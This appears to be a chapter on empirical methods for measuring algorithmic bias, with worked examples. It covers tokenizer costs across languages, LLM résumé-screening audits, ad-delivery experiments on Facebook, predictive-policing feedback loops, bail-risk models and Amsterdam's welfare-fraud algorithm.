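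Petrov and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages*, compared translations of the same text and found that some languages needed up to 15 times as many tokens as others. Some people therefore pay more for the same message when the price per token is uniform. OpenAI reduced the differences when it introduced a new set of tokens with GPT-4o in 2024, and it published token counts for translations of one short greeting.

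| Language | Old tokens | New tokens | Old cost relative to English | New cost relative to English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 27 | 24 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Spanish | 29 | 26 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Hindi | 90 | 31 | 3.3 | 1.3 |
| Gujarati | 145 | 33 | 5.4 | 1.4 |
| Telugu | 159 | 45 | 5.9 | 1.9 |

At $2 per million tokens, sending the greeting a million times with the new tokens costs $48 in English and $90 in Telugu. The table shows that the size of the penalty depends on how the developer builds the tokens. It does not show the average cost of using any of the languages, because OpenAI chose both the greeting and the languages. The effect of under-representation in the training sample is much easier to trace here than for faces or voices, because anyone with the list of tokens can count them.

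### Swapping the names on résumés

Researchers can test AI résumé screening with the same design that economists use to test employers, but findings differ on which group benefits. Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested three models that rank résumés by how closely they match a job description. The models favoured white-associated names in 85% of the comparisons and women's names in 11%.

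Most chatbots tested in 2025 favoured women instead:

- An, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, had five models score about 361,000 résumés with randomly assigned names and details. Women got higher scores than men with similar qualifications, while Black men got lower ones. The researchers estimated that these differences would change the chance of being hired by about 1 to 3 percentage points.
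- Rozado (2025), in *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions*, made 22 models choose between a man and a woman for jobs in 70 professions, then swapped the names and asked again. The models chose the woman 57% of the time. They also chose whichever candidate came first in the prompt more than 60% of the time, which would have distorted the comparison if women had always come first.
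- Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found little bias with simple prompts that warned against discrimination. When they added realistic details, such as a description of the company and an instruction to be highly selective, interview rates differed by up to 12%, in favour of Black over white candidates and women over men.

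The tasks differ enough to explain some of the disagreement. Some tests match text to a job advertisement, while others score one candidate or choose between two, and the last study shows that a few extra paragraphs in the prompt can reveal a bias. The models also differ. The 2026 study of invented résumés in Singapore found another pattern, with Chinese men doing best, but it varied languages and hobbies instead of names. Each test is therefore good evidence about the model and prompt it used, but weak evidence about AI hiring in general.

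A system can also pass a name test and still select different shares of each group. Suppose a program ignores names and recommends everyone whose work history has no gaps. If 60% of applicants from group A and 40% from group B have such a history, it recommends those shares of each group, an impact ratio of 0.67. Swapping the names doesn't change its recommendations, so the program passes. The test detects direct discrimination by name, but because it keeps the rest of the résumé the same, it misses the effects of every other difference between real applicants' résumés, including any that systemic discrimination produced.

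A name test can even find a bias in favour of the group that is selected less often. Suppose the program also recommends 5% of the applicants who have gaps in their work history, but only if they have a name typical of group B. Putting B names on A's résumés would raise the selection rate from 60% to 62%, so the test would find a bias in favour of B. Among real applicants, the program would still select only 43% of B. Records from pymetrics show that this kind of gap also occurs in practice. Its models scored games, which had no names to swap, and still had adverse impact on Black applicants in about a tenth of the positions tested.

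A recommendation's effect on an applicant also depends on the recruiter who reads it. Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, had 528 people choose candidates with help from a simulated AI that favoured particular races. Without its advice, they chose white and non-white candidates at similar rates. When the simulated bias was severe, they followed its recommendations about 90% of the time. The participants were not filling real jobs. A recruiter might be more careful if they had to work with the new employee, or less careful if they had 2,000 other applications to read.

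## Field experiments on online advertising

Researchers test advertising platforms by buying real advertisements, aiming them at everyone alike, and checking whom the platform shows them to. They can't test a platform in isolation, because who sees an advertisement depends partly on what thousands of other advertisers are paying that day.

### How a platform chooses who sees an advertisement

The advertiser supplies text, a picture and a link, then chooses an audience, a budget and an objective, such as getting clicks or reaching as many people as possible. Each time someone in that audience opens the site, the platform runs an auction among the advertisers who want to reach that person. On Meta's platforms, according to Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, the winner is the advertisement with the highest total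 value:

$$\text{total value} = \text{bid} \times \text{estimated action rate} + \text{quality score}$$

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that this person will do what the advertiser wants, which is often to click. Advertisers generally set only a budget and let Meta bid for them, so they don't learn what it bid for any particular person.

Suppose an employer bids $1 a click, and the platform predicts that 1% of men and 1% of women will click. Leaving the quality score aside, the employer is offering 1 cent a view. Other advertisers offer more than that for 40% of men's views and 60% of women's, because shops pay extra to reach women. Out of 1,000 views by each sex, the employer wins 600 by men and 400 by women. The impact ratio is 400/600, or 0.67, even though the employer asked for both sexes and the platform applied one formula to everyone. A higher bid would narrow the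 gap. If rivals offer more than 2 cents for only 10% of men's views and 15% of women's, a $2 bid wins 900 views by men and 850 by women.

Differences in predicted relevance can produce the same result. Suppose rival advertisers bid the same for men and women, but the platform predicts that 1.5% of men and 0.8% of women will click. The employer's bid of $1 per click is then worth 1.5 cents for a man's view and 0.8 cents for a woman's. If the best rival offer is below 1.5 cents for 60% of views and below 0.8 cents for 40%, the employer again wins 600 of 1,000 views by men and 400 of 1,000 by women. The employer sees only those totals, so finding out whether price or relevance caused the gap requires an experiment that changes one and holds the other fixed.

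### A science careers advertisement in 191 countries

For *Algorithmic Bias?*, Lambrecht and Tucker (2019) worked with a small careers website to run a Facebook advertisement for "Information about STEM careers" (science, technology, engineering and mathematics). They aimed it at all adults in 191 countries. The website offered up to 20 cents a click, and raised this limit to as much as 60 cents in 29 countries where too few people were seeing the advertisement. Facebook showed it 28% more often to men than to women (2.53 million times versus 1.98 million).

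Women showed at least as much interest as men, clicking on 0.167% of the advertisements they saw, compared with 0.131%. They also made up 54% of Facebook's US users and were more active than men.

Lambrecht and Tucker also checked whether the algorithm had learned local prejudice. The gap in the number of people reached did not vary significantly with a country's female employment, girls' schooling or legal equality. This check is weaker than the others because the World Bank had figures for only 42 to 90 countries, depending on the measure, and the researchers counted every country without data as below the median. When they counted total views instead of people, the gap was larger where more women worked and smaller where more girls had secondary schooling.

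The remaining possible explanation is price. Facebook used to suggest bids to advertisers for each group, and on average these were about 5 cents higher for women. The table compares the gap in views with the approximate difference in suggested bids.

| Age | Extra views for men | Extra suggested bid for women |
|---|---|---|
| 18–24 | 15% | 1 cent |
| 25–34 | 34% | 12 cents |
| 35–44 | 45% | 10 cents |
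| 45–54 | 37% | 3 cents |
| 55 and over | 22% | 8 cents |

Across age groups, the gap between men and women in how often they saw the ad only loosely matches the gap in the price of reaching them. Both gaps are smallest for the youngest adults and large between 25 and 44, but older people don't follow the pattern. The campaign also paid almost exactly 12 cents a click for each sex. This is weak evidence against the price explanation, because a campaign with a bid ceiling loses the auctions that would cost more, so its average price reveals little about them. Lambrecht and Tucker, who could not see the auctions, call their evidence on rivals' bids suggestive.

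In separate data from an online retailer, women who clicked on an advertisement were more likely than men to put something in their basket, which gives shops a reason to pay more to reach women. Similar careers advertisements on Google's display network, Instagram and Twitter also went to more men than women. On Instagram, men got 86% of the views, but they also clicked more often there, so relevance may have added to the effect of price.

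Lambrecht and Tucker tried the obvious remedy, a separate campaign for each sex. Facebook rejected the advertisement because its anti-discrimination rules bar job advertisers from excluding either sex.

### Changing the budget, then the picture

Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, tested the effect of price by running the same Facebook advertisement with daily budgets from $1 to $50. The audience was more than 55% male at very low budgets and less than 45% male at high ones. Because only the budget changed, this is better evidence than the suggested bids, though it doesn't show what competing advertisers bid.

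The team then kept the budget the same and changed the content. An advertisement for bodybuilding went to an audience that was more than 75% male, and one for cosmetics to an audience that was more than 90% female. Most of the difference came from the picture. To test whether viewers' reactions caused the difference, the researchers made pictures 98% transparent, so that people saw a white square but software could still read the image. Among all US users, the audience was still about 60% male for stereotypically masculine pictures and 45% male for feminine ones. Viewers can't have reacted to pictures they couldn't see, so Facebook's software was probably classifying the images and predicting who would be interested.

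Job and housing advertisements also reached different audiences depending on what they offered. The team advertised 11 kinds of job, using five pictures for each, with the same target audience, budget and timing. The people who saw the advertisements were 90% male and 72% white for lumber jobs, 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs, and 75% Black for jobs at taxi companies. In a separate test of housing advertisements, the audience was about 73% Black for luxury rentals and 51% Black for cheap houses to buy.

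Within each test, the advertisements competed against the same rivals for the same people at the same time, so rivals' prices alone can't explain why their audiences differed. A 73% Black audience doesn't by itself show that content had an effect, because Black users might have been cheaper to reach or online more often that day, which could have shifted every advertisement's audience. Only the differences between audiences are evidence of such an effect, and in the job and housing tests the team could not tell which part of the content mattered.

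Facebook doesn't report viewers' race, so the researchers inferred it from location. They uploaded lists of North Carolina voters, whose registration records include their race. The white voters came from one set of areas and the Black voters from another, so a viewer's location indicated their race. They ran each housing advertisement a second time with the areas swapped, so that local tastes in housing would not look like racial differences. About 10% of views came from outside the chosen areas, and some voters had probably moved from one set of areas to the other. As in the tax-audit study, mixing the groups shrinks the measured gap. If 5% of each group were in the wrong set of areas, a true difference of 40 percentage points between two advertisements would appear as 36.

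### Jobs that need the same qualifications

Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, tested whether differences in qualifications could explain who Facebook showed job ads to. They advertised pairs of jobs that had similar requirements but were at employers or in industries with different shares of women. One pair was for delivery drivers at Domino's, where 98% of drivers were men, and at Instacart, where more than half were women. The other pairs were for software engineers at Nvidia and Netflix, and for sales staff at a car dealer and a jeweller. They ran both ads in each pair at the same time, to the same audience, on both Facebook and LinkedIn, and repeated each test three times.

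On Facebook, all nine tests found a significant difference in the same direction as the sex imbalance in the existing workforce. For example, men made up a larger share of the audience for the Domino's advertisement than for the Instacart one. On LinkedIn, eight of the nine tests found no significant difference and the ninth was barely significant. Nine tests at the usual 5% level have a 37% chance of producing at least one false alarm, so the ninth result is weak evidence of a problem. But the LinkedIn tests were less precise, because the team inferred sex from location and LinkedIn hid the location of 31–43% of views in the runs for which the team gives a breakdown.

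The advertiser's objective explained only part of the skew. For these advertisements, the team had asked Facebook to find people likely to apply or click, so Facebook might say it was only doing what the advertiser requested. When the team instead asked it to reach as many people as possible, the gaps shrank but remained significant in seven of nine tests.

Pairing the jobs controls for qualifications but not for interest. Women may be more likely than men to click on an advertisement for Instacart, so Facebook's predictions could be accurate. Outsiders can't check because they don't see the predictions. However, when Ali and colleagues swapped the bodybuilding and cosmetics pictures partway through a campaign, the shares of men and women reversed within an hour, although neither sex's click rate changed significantly. That suggests the software was relying on what it had learned about such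 pictures rather than on how people were responding to these advertisements. Even accurate predictions would tend to preserve the existing makeup of the workforce, since people who never see a vacancy are less likely to apply for it.

### Meta's system for evening out delivery

In June 2022 the US government sued Meta, alleging that its housing advertisements discriminated by race, sex and other traits. The two sides settled within days, on terms given in the Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc. (S.D.N.Y.)*. Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum at the time. It also stopped using a tool that found audiences for housing advertisements and agreed to build a Variance Reduction System (VRS).

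The system compares two shares for each group. One is the group's share, $e_g$, of all the advertisements that the eligible audience has seen in the past 30 days. The other is its share, $d_g$, of the views of this particular advertisement. The variance is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_g \lvert e_g - d_g\rvert$$

If men and women see equal numbers of advertisements overall, the employer's 600 and 400 views give a variance of 10%. The settlement required a variance of 10% or less by sex for 91.7% of housing advertisements with at least 1,000 views, and by race for 81%. Like LinkedIn, Meta estimates race from surnames and locations.

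When a group falls behind its share, the system raises or lowers bids to narrow the gap. It works on the result, so it doesn't need to identify whether price or relevance caused the gap. The part that adjusts the bids receives a numerical summary of the viewer and the latest variance for the advertisement, but not any individual's race or sex. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) points out that if the system succeeds, the effect is the same as using those traits directly.

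Imana and colleagues tested the system in their 2025 audit by running copies of the same advertisement with and without the "housing" label that activates it. They used advertisements for other products, because Meta may refuse housing advertisements that lack the label. In all 18 comparisons by race, the variance was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it. The variance by sex was below 5% even without the system in 15 of 18 comparisons.

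The racial result is convincing evidence that the system makes delivery more uniform, but weaker evidence that delivery matches the eligible audience. Outsiders can't see that audience's racial makeup, so the team estimated it by averaging the results of the advertisements with VRS, and those advertisements would tend to resemble their own average anyway.

When VRS evened out delivery, advertisements reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12%. In four of six tests of a hair-product advertisement, both of the groups being compared saw less of it. The team reports that dividing the budget instead reached more people in every group at a lower cost than VRS.

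The settlement's targets also leave gaps. Showing an advertisement once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman counts as perfectly balanced. An advertisement with 1,000 views counts as much as one with a million, so Meta could in principle meet the 81% target while exempting the largest campaigns. The team used political advertisements as a guide to typical sizes and calculated that this could leave out 79% of all views, though they don't show that Meta does this.

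ProPublica reported that the settlement covers only housing. Meta announced in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) that it would also apply VRS to US job and credit advertisements, but VRS appears to work less well for these. The audience for the hair-product advertisement was 60–65% Black without VRS, 43–44% with the housing label, and 55–60% with the job and credit labels. This comparison used a single advertisement, repeated three times.

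An outside reviewer, Guidehouse, confirmed that Meta met the housing targets, but it relied on totals supplied by Meta and had to supplement them with artificial data it created. The Justice Department said in 2023 that court oversight would last until 27 June 2026. It is unclear whether Meta has kept the system running since that date.

### Job advertisements in Europe

On 18 February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Meta had indirectly discriminated by sex when showing job advertisements to Dutch Facebook users. A Dutch women's rights foundation and the campaign group Global Witness had requested the ruling, according to MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*. The institute found that Facebook showed ads for "typically female professions" mainly to women, and that Meta should have monitored and adjusted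 its algorithm, Dotto reports in *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*. France's equality watchdog reached a similar conclusion, which Meta rejected, according to Digital Watch's *Meta rejects French ruling over gender bias in Facebook job ads*.

One remedy, which Ali and colleagues raise, would be to stop using relevance predictions for job advertisements. That would remove the stereotyping by job, but shops could still outbid employers to show ads to women.

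## Simulations and field data on decisions that shape later data

Predictive policing is the standard example of a feedback loop. Software uses records of past crime to estimate where crime is likely, and the police send extra patrols there. Officers on patrol find and record offences that nobody would have reported, so the next estimate for those streets goes up, even if crime is no more common there than elsewhere. An offence on an unpatrolled street is recorded only if somebody reports it. This loop can run without any change in how residents behave, unlike the one in labour markets, where low expectations come true because workers respond to them.

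The best-known program, PredPol, predicts a rate of crime for each small area of a city. Its formula, which Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) describe in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, is

$$\lambda(t) = \mu + \sum_{t_i < t} \theta\omega e^{-\omega(t-t_i)}$$

where $\mu$ is the area's long-term rate and each past crime, at time $t_i$, adds an amount that fades, like the aftershocks of an earthquake. The constants $\theta$ and $\omega$ set the size of the aftershocks and how fast they fade. Race is not an input.

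### Drug patrols in Oakland

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, applied PredPol's published formula to police records of drug crime in Oakland, California. They also estimated how many drug users lived in each part of the city, using a national health survey that did not depend on the police. Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city, but two mostly non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the rest of Oakland. In a simulation of 2011, the program would have targeted Black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents.

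The records were already skewed, so that result did not depend on a feedback loop. Recorded crime partly measures past policing, just as medical costs partly measure past access to care. To study the loop, Lum and Isaac simulated the year again, adding 20% to the recorded crime wherever the program sent patrols. The predicted crime rate in those places increasingly exceeded the rate elsewhere.

Critics objected that PredPol doesn't predict drug crime, that it uses crime reports rather than arrests, and that people don't always take drugs at home. In HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum replied that the Oakland data did include reports without an arrest, and that about 65% of the incidents were for possession, which mostly happens indoors. She added that extra detections in targeted places would distort even perfectly representative records. This answers the objection about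 where people take drugs well, but it makes the result depend on the assumed 20% increase in detections. The Markup (2021) also points out that the study did not use PredPol's actual predictions.

### The urn model

Ensign and colleagues reduced the loop to an urn of coloured balls. One officer covers two districts, A and B, and each ball stands for a crime record from one of them. Each round has three steps:

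1. Draw a ball at random and put it back. The officer patrols the district it stands for.
2. The officer finds a crime there with a probability equal to the district's true crime rate, $\lambda_A$ or $\lambda_B$.
3. If the officer finds a crime, add another ball for that district.

Here is one possible run, starting with one ball for each district and a crime rate of 50% in both.

| Round | Chance of patrolling A | District patrolled | Crime found? | Balls afterwards |
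|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | A | Yes | 2 A, 1 B |
| 2 | 67% | A | No | 2 A, 1 B |
| 3 | 67% | A | Yes | 3 A, 1 B |
| 4 | 75% | B | Yes | 3 A, 2 B |
| 5 | 60% | A | Yes | 4 A, 2 B |

A now has twice as many records as B, although the officer found crime less often per visit in A (three of four visits) than in B (the only visit). The urn contains no count of visits, so the records don't show whether A's lead comes from more patrols or more crime.

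When the true crime rates are equal, A's long-run share of patrols is a random draw from a $\text{Beta}(n_A, n_B)$ distribution, where $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the starting numbers of balls. If the urn starts with one ball of each kind, every share from 0 to 100% is equally likely. If it starts with 60 balls for A and 40 for B, A's share averages 60% and usually ends up between 50% and 70%. Further patrolling tends neither to increase the starting imbalance nor to correct it.

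When the districts' crime rates differ even slightly, the district with more crime eventually gets all the patrols. With rates of 10% in A and 11% in B, a proportionate split would be 48% to 52%, but B's share approaches 100%. This can take a very long time. Each time A's number of balls grows tenfold, the ratio of B's balls to A's typically rises by only 26%. If each district starts with 100 balls, B would typically get 90% of the patrols only after about 3.5 trillion recorded crimes.

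The loop runs much faster if the rates are further apart or if old records drop out of the data, as they do in PredPol. Ensign and colleagues simulated this with Oakland's figures, giving every ball a 1% chance of disappearing after each round. The two neighbourhoods with the most recorded drug crime started with 609 and 379 balls. Estimated drug use would have justified sending 56.7% of patrols to the first, but its share rose to 100% over 1,000 simulated days.

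Their correction is to discard records in proportion to how often the police visit. Suppose both districts have a crime rate of 10%, and the officer spends 90 days in A and 10 in B. The officer finds about nine crimes in A and one in B. Discarding 90% of the records from A and 10% of those from B leaves about 0.9 records for each. In the urn, this means drawing a second ball whenever the officer finds a crime, and adding the new ball only if the second ball is for the other district. A's share then settles at $\lambda_A/(\lambda_A+\lambda_B)$, the proportionate split. The same filter worked in a simulation of PredPol without changing the program.

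Crimes that residents report weaken the loop, since reports come in regardless of where the officer is. If the true crime rates are 10% in A and 20% in B, and reports and discoveries count equally, A ends up with 27% of patrols, compared with 33% if patrols were proportional to crime and zero if only discoveries counted. This calculation assumes that residents of both districts are equally likely to report a crime. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) reports that Akpinar and colleagues simulated crime in Bogotá using each district's reporting rate, and that the software predicted fewer hot spots where victims reported less, whatever the true level of crime. Residents of those districts would get too little protection.

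### Outcomes known only for people who were released

Judges and lenders have a different gap in their data. A judge can find out whether a defendant misses court only by releasing the defendant, and a lender can find out whether an applicant repays only by making the loan. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. It exists even when a model is trained only once, but it becomes part of a feedback loop only if later models are trained on the outcomes of earlier models' decisions.

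*Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2021) estimates the missing outcomes in New York City, where 268 judges made bail decisions in 595,186 cases between 2008 and 2013. Cases were assigned to judges almost at random, so lenient and strict judges saw similar defendants. If judges who release 70%, 80% and 90% of defendants see misconduct by 24%, 26% and 28% of the people they release, extending that line to an imaginary judge who releases everyone gives 30%. This is an estimate of the misconduct rate for all defendants, including those whom real judges detained.

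Using this method, the team estimated that 34.6% of white defendants and 43.6% of Black defendants would miss court or be arrested again if released. They then built an algorithm that predicted misconduct without using race. At the city's actual release rate of 73%, it recommended release for white defendants 10.4 percentage points more often than for Black defendants. Among defendants with the same potential for misconduct, the gap was 7.9 points. Using only released defendants would have understated this gap by 1.2 points, so selective labels distorted the measurement only slightly. They could matter more for a lender that rejects most applicants, because estimating outcomes for all applicants would require much more extrapolation.

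*Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2021) found a similar pattern in judges' own decisions. It attributed two-thirds of the racial gap in release rates to unequal treatment of defendants with the same potential for misconduct.

*Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2024), a draft of an article published in 2025, explains how a race-blind model can give Black defendants higher risk scores than white defendants with the same potential for misconduct. Suppose the Black defendants have on average 0.5 more prior convictions than the comparable white defendants, and the model adds 4 points of risk for each conviction. That input adds 2 points to the gap. Across all inputs, a conventional model's risk scores were 2.5 percentage points (8%) higher for Black defendants than for comparable white ones. Subtracting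 the racial difference in each input before fitting the model removed the gap. The new model's average squared error was also 12.1% lower, because the team had corrected for the missing outcomes.

Biased records may not explain all of these gaps. The estimated base rates differ, and Kleinberg and colleagues proved that even a calibrated score would then leave some gap between groups among people with the same outcome. But the base rates measure new arrests, which depend partly on where the police patrol.

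### How unequal surveillance multiplies false alerts

Uneven observation can harm a group without any feedback. Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, considers a system that checks everyone against 100 suspicious attributes, such as having been near a crime scene, and flags anyone who matches at least three. Two neighbourhoods each have 100,000 innocent residents. In A, where surveillance is light, each attribute has a 0.5% chance of matching a resident by coincidence. In B, where surveillance is heavy, the chance is 2%. The average resident therefore has 0.5 coincidental matches in A and 2 in B. If $\lambda$ is that average and $m$ is the number of matches required, the chance of a false alert is approximately

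$$q = 1 - \sum_{j=0}^{m-1} e^{-\lambda}\frac{\lambda^j}{j!}$$

The first row of the table is Pollanen's case, and the others apply the same formula to stricter thresholds.

| Matches required | Innocent people flagged in A | Innocent people flagged in B | B relative to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,440 | 32,330 | 22 times |
| 4 | 175 | 14,290 | 82 times |
| 5 | 17 | 5,270 | about 300 times |

If surveillance produces four times as many coincidences in one neighbourhood as in another, it produces 22 times as many false alerts there. Applying a stricter threshold to both neighbourhoods spares many people in each from false alerts, but increases the ratio between them.

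Setting different thresholds in A and B could nearly equalize their false-alert rates, so Pollanen's conclusion that only equal surveillance can produce equal outcomes is too strong. Requiring six matches in B and three in A would bring the rates to 1.7% and 1.4%, respectively. But the system would no longer treat A and B identically, and it would probably miss more real offenders in B. The example also assumes that matches are independent, whereas someone who works near one crime scene may often pass several others.

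### Field data on predictive policing

A simulation can show that a process would produce a gap if it ran as modelled, but even the direction of the gap can depend on the city and the data. Semsar and colleagues simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore and compared predictive software with hot-spot policing, an older method that sends officers to areas with high recorded crime. Both developed feedback loops. The predictive software was fairer and more accurate over the period, but its bias grew faster. In some versions it sent more officers to white neighbourhoods, the reverse of the Oakland result.

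The main field test of predictive policing took place in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers received a map of 20 target areas, drawn by either an algorithm or a police analyst, with the choice between the two maps made at random. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, found no significant difference in the racial make-up of arrests between algorithm days and analyst days. Arrests inside the target areas were roughly twice as high on algorithm days, but the algorithm's areas also had more crime, and arrests per crime were no higher.

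Two of the three researchers co-founded PredPol, but the trial's design is a bigger limitation than this conflict of interest. The trial compared the algorithm with human analysts, who may already have been sending patrols to the same neighbourhoods. The algorithm predicted burglary and car theft, which victims usually report themselves, so patrols had little chance to inflate the records. Crimes from algorithm days and analyst days also went into the same police records, so a feedback loop that started on algorithm days could have influenced the analysts' maps too. The trial is decent evidence that switching from analysts to this software did not quickly change the racial mix of arrests, but very weak evidence about what happens after years of use.

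Jabri (2023), in *Algorithmic Policing*, studied how patrols affect crime. In November 2019, a police force serving more than a million people added two types of burglary to the list of crimes that the PredPol software used to choose 500-foot-square boxes as target areas. The software kept calculating boxes based on the original list, but officers no longer received them. Jabri could therefore compare boxes of similar predicted risk that officers did and did not receive. When officers received a box, serious property and violent crime there fell by roughly 30%, with no sign that it moved to neighbouring boxes. There is weak evidence that traffic incidents rose.

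Patrols can lower or raise a box's predicted risk. The risk falls when a patrol deters burglars, because fewer burglaries enter the records, and rises when a patrol uncovers traffic or drug offences that are then recorded. Jabri points out that the direction of the loop depends on which crimes the software uses. The urn model leaves out deterrence, so it fits drug possession much better than burglary.

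Jabri's data also don't show officers returning to the same few boxes indefinitely. Of the 1,924 boxes that the original version selected at least once over about nine months, 83% were on the list for 30 or fewer day shifts. The boxes are small, though, so the list could change often while patrols stayed in the same neighbourhood.

Racial gaps in arrests can grow even while a feedback loop is weakening itself. Jabri found that arrests for serious violence fell among white people in and around the boxes officers were assigned to patrol, with no matching fall among Black people. She had no data on where officers went, so she measured the effect of assigning them a box, not of the time they spent in it.

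Another randomised trial, in Philadelphia, used crimes reported by victims. According to the National Academies' *Place-Based Predictive Policing* (2025), property crime fell 31% in areas with marked police cars, a drop of only three crimes in three months. Violent crime did not change. Jerry Ratcliffe, who helped run the trial, argues that predictive policing should be compared with what police already do, since sergeants have always guessed where to send officers. Many early programs have ended or changed, but police software now commonly includes some kind of prediction.

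### Evidence that depends on past injustice

Even if the records are accurate and there is no feedback loop, acting on them may still be unfair if they predict crime because of past injustice. In *Evidence Without Injustice*, Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti (2025) propose asking whether a piece of evidence would still be informative in a similar world without that injustice. If not, they think the police should be more cautious about using it to impose burdens on people.

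Loi and colleagues compare two imaginary systems that both send more patrols to minority neighbourhoods. One predicts crime from each area's history. The other responds to reports of violent crime by searching footage from cameras spread evenly across the city. They argue that without segregation and disinvestment, crime would be less concentrated and an area's history would be of little use for predicting its future crime, but cameras would still record whoever was there. Only the camera system therefore passes their test.

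But a real system can partly pass the test and partly fail it. Loi and colleagues accept that even in a just society, crime would cluster around busy stations and nightlife, and a run of burglaries on one street would still predict more. PredPol's formula combines both kinds of evidence. The aftershock terms would often pass, while the long-term rate $\mu$ would pass near a station and fail where it reflects segregation. To apply the test to a particular prediction, someone would have to know why crime is high there.

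The camera system passes the test partly because its cameras are spread evenly. If one neighbourhood had four times as many cameras, each recording would still be good evidence of who was there, but the cameras would record innocent residents near crime scenes more often, as in Pollanen's example. Evidence can therefore pass the test and still contribute to very unequal false alerts.

Loi and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about supportive uses of crime records. If an area's record reflects past disinvestment, they see that as an extra reason to use it when deciding where to install street lights or pay for community mediation.

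## Attempts to remove a disparity, and what they reveal about its cause

If engineers change one suspected cause of a gap and the gap closes, they have good evidence that the cause was real. For example, when researchers retrained the health-care score to predict illness instead of cost, the Black share of the patients it selected nearly doubled. A failed repair can be just as informative. Fitting a separate credit model for each group barely changed the gap in accuracy, which counts against the idea that the gap arose merely because the formula suited white borrowers better.

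Some repairs would close a gap whatever its cause, so their success is not evidence for any particular cause. An employer who lowers the pass mark for one group, for example, can equalise the pass rates whether the gap came from a poor test, unequal schooling or chance.

### Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model

In 2019 Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, an algorithm to screen welfare applications. Until then, caseworkers had decided which applications looked suspicious. Investigators could demand those applicants' bank records or visit their homes, and more than half of the investigations found nothing wrong. The city hoped the algorithm would flag fewer people for investigation and find more errors.

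The city gave journalists its code and ran tests for them. The fullest accounts are Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. The model scored each application on 15 inputs, including assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file, and flagged any above 0.56. The city left out sex, nationality and age, as well as obvious proxies such as postcodes.

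The first version still flagged non-Dutch applicants much more often. How unfair it looked depended on the measure.

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, among all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those with nothing to investigate (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The disparity is reversed in the last row because the base rates differed. The figures imply that 47% of the Dutch applications and 60% of the others warranted investigation. The city chose to equalise the second row, which spreads the burden of needless investigations evenly. That measure is also practical because it requires checking only the applications the model flagged.

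By the city's measure, the model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city then ran the same test on its caseworkers and found that they more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals, so the model had not simply copied their screening.

To correct the gap by nationality, the data scientists changed how much each past case counted in training. Suppose the records cover 100 Western and 100 non-Western people, and investigators found errors in 40 of the Western cases and 60 of the non-Western ones. Counting each Western case with an error as 1.25 cases and each non-Western one as 0.83 brings both totals to 50. Swapping these weights for cases without errors brings those totals to 50 as well. Nationality no longer predicts errors in the weighted data, so inputs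 that stand in for nationality help the model much less.

In tests, this removed almost all of the gap between Western and non-Western applicants, and the model seemed 20% more accurate than caseworkers. However, the gap in the last row of the table grew, and so did a gap the city had not looked for, which disadvantaged full-time parents. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that balancing the model by nationality would not guarantee fair treatment of, for example, migrant women.

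The successful test was weak evidence about the cause of the disparity, because reweighting breaks the link between nationality and recorded errors whether that link came from prejudiced investigators, forms that newcomers find harder to fill in, or something else. The city acknowledged that its labels for past cases were open to subjective interpretation.

### What happened in the live pilot

In *Researchworthiness*, its public entry about the system in the Algorithm Register, the city wrote that the model judged applications better than staff did and treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. The city then ran the model on nearly 1,600 live applications in mid-2023. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had and was no better at finding applications that deserved a closer look. It was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than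 men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than others.

The model probably flagged too many people because more than half of its training cases warranted investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. Suppose half of the training cases and 10% of live applications warrant investigation, and nothing else differs. An application that scores 0.56 then has a 12% chance of warranting investigation, and the city would need a cut-off of about 0.92 to flag only those with at least a 56% chance. Lighthouse Reports points out that a higher cut-off would have been an easy fix.

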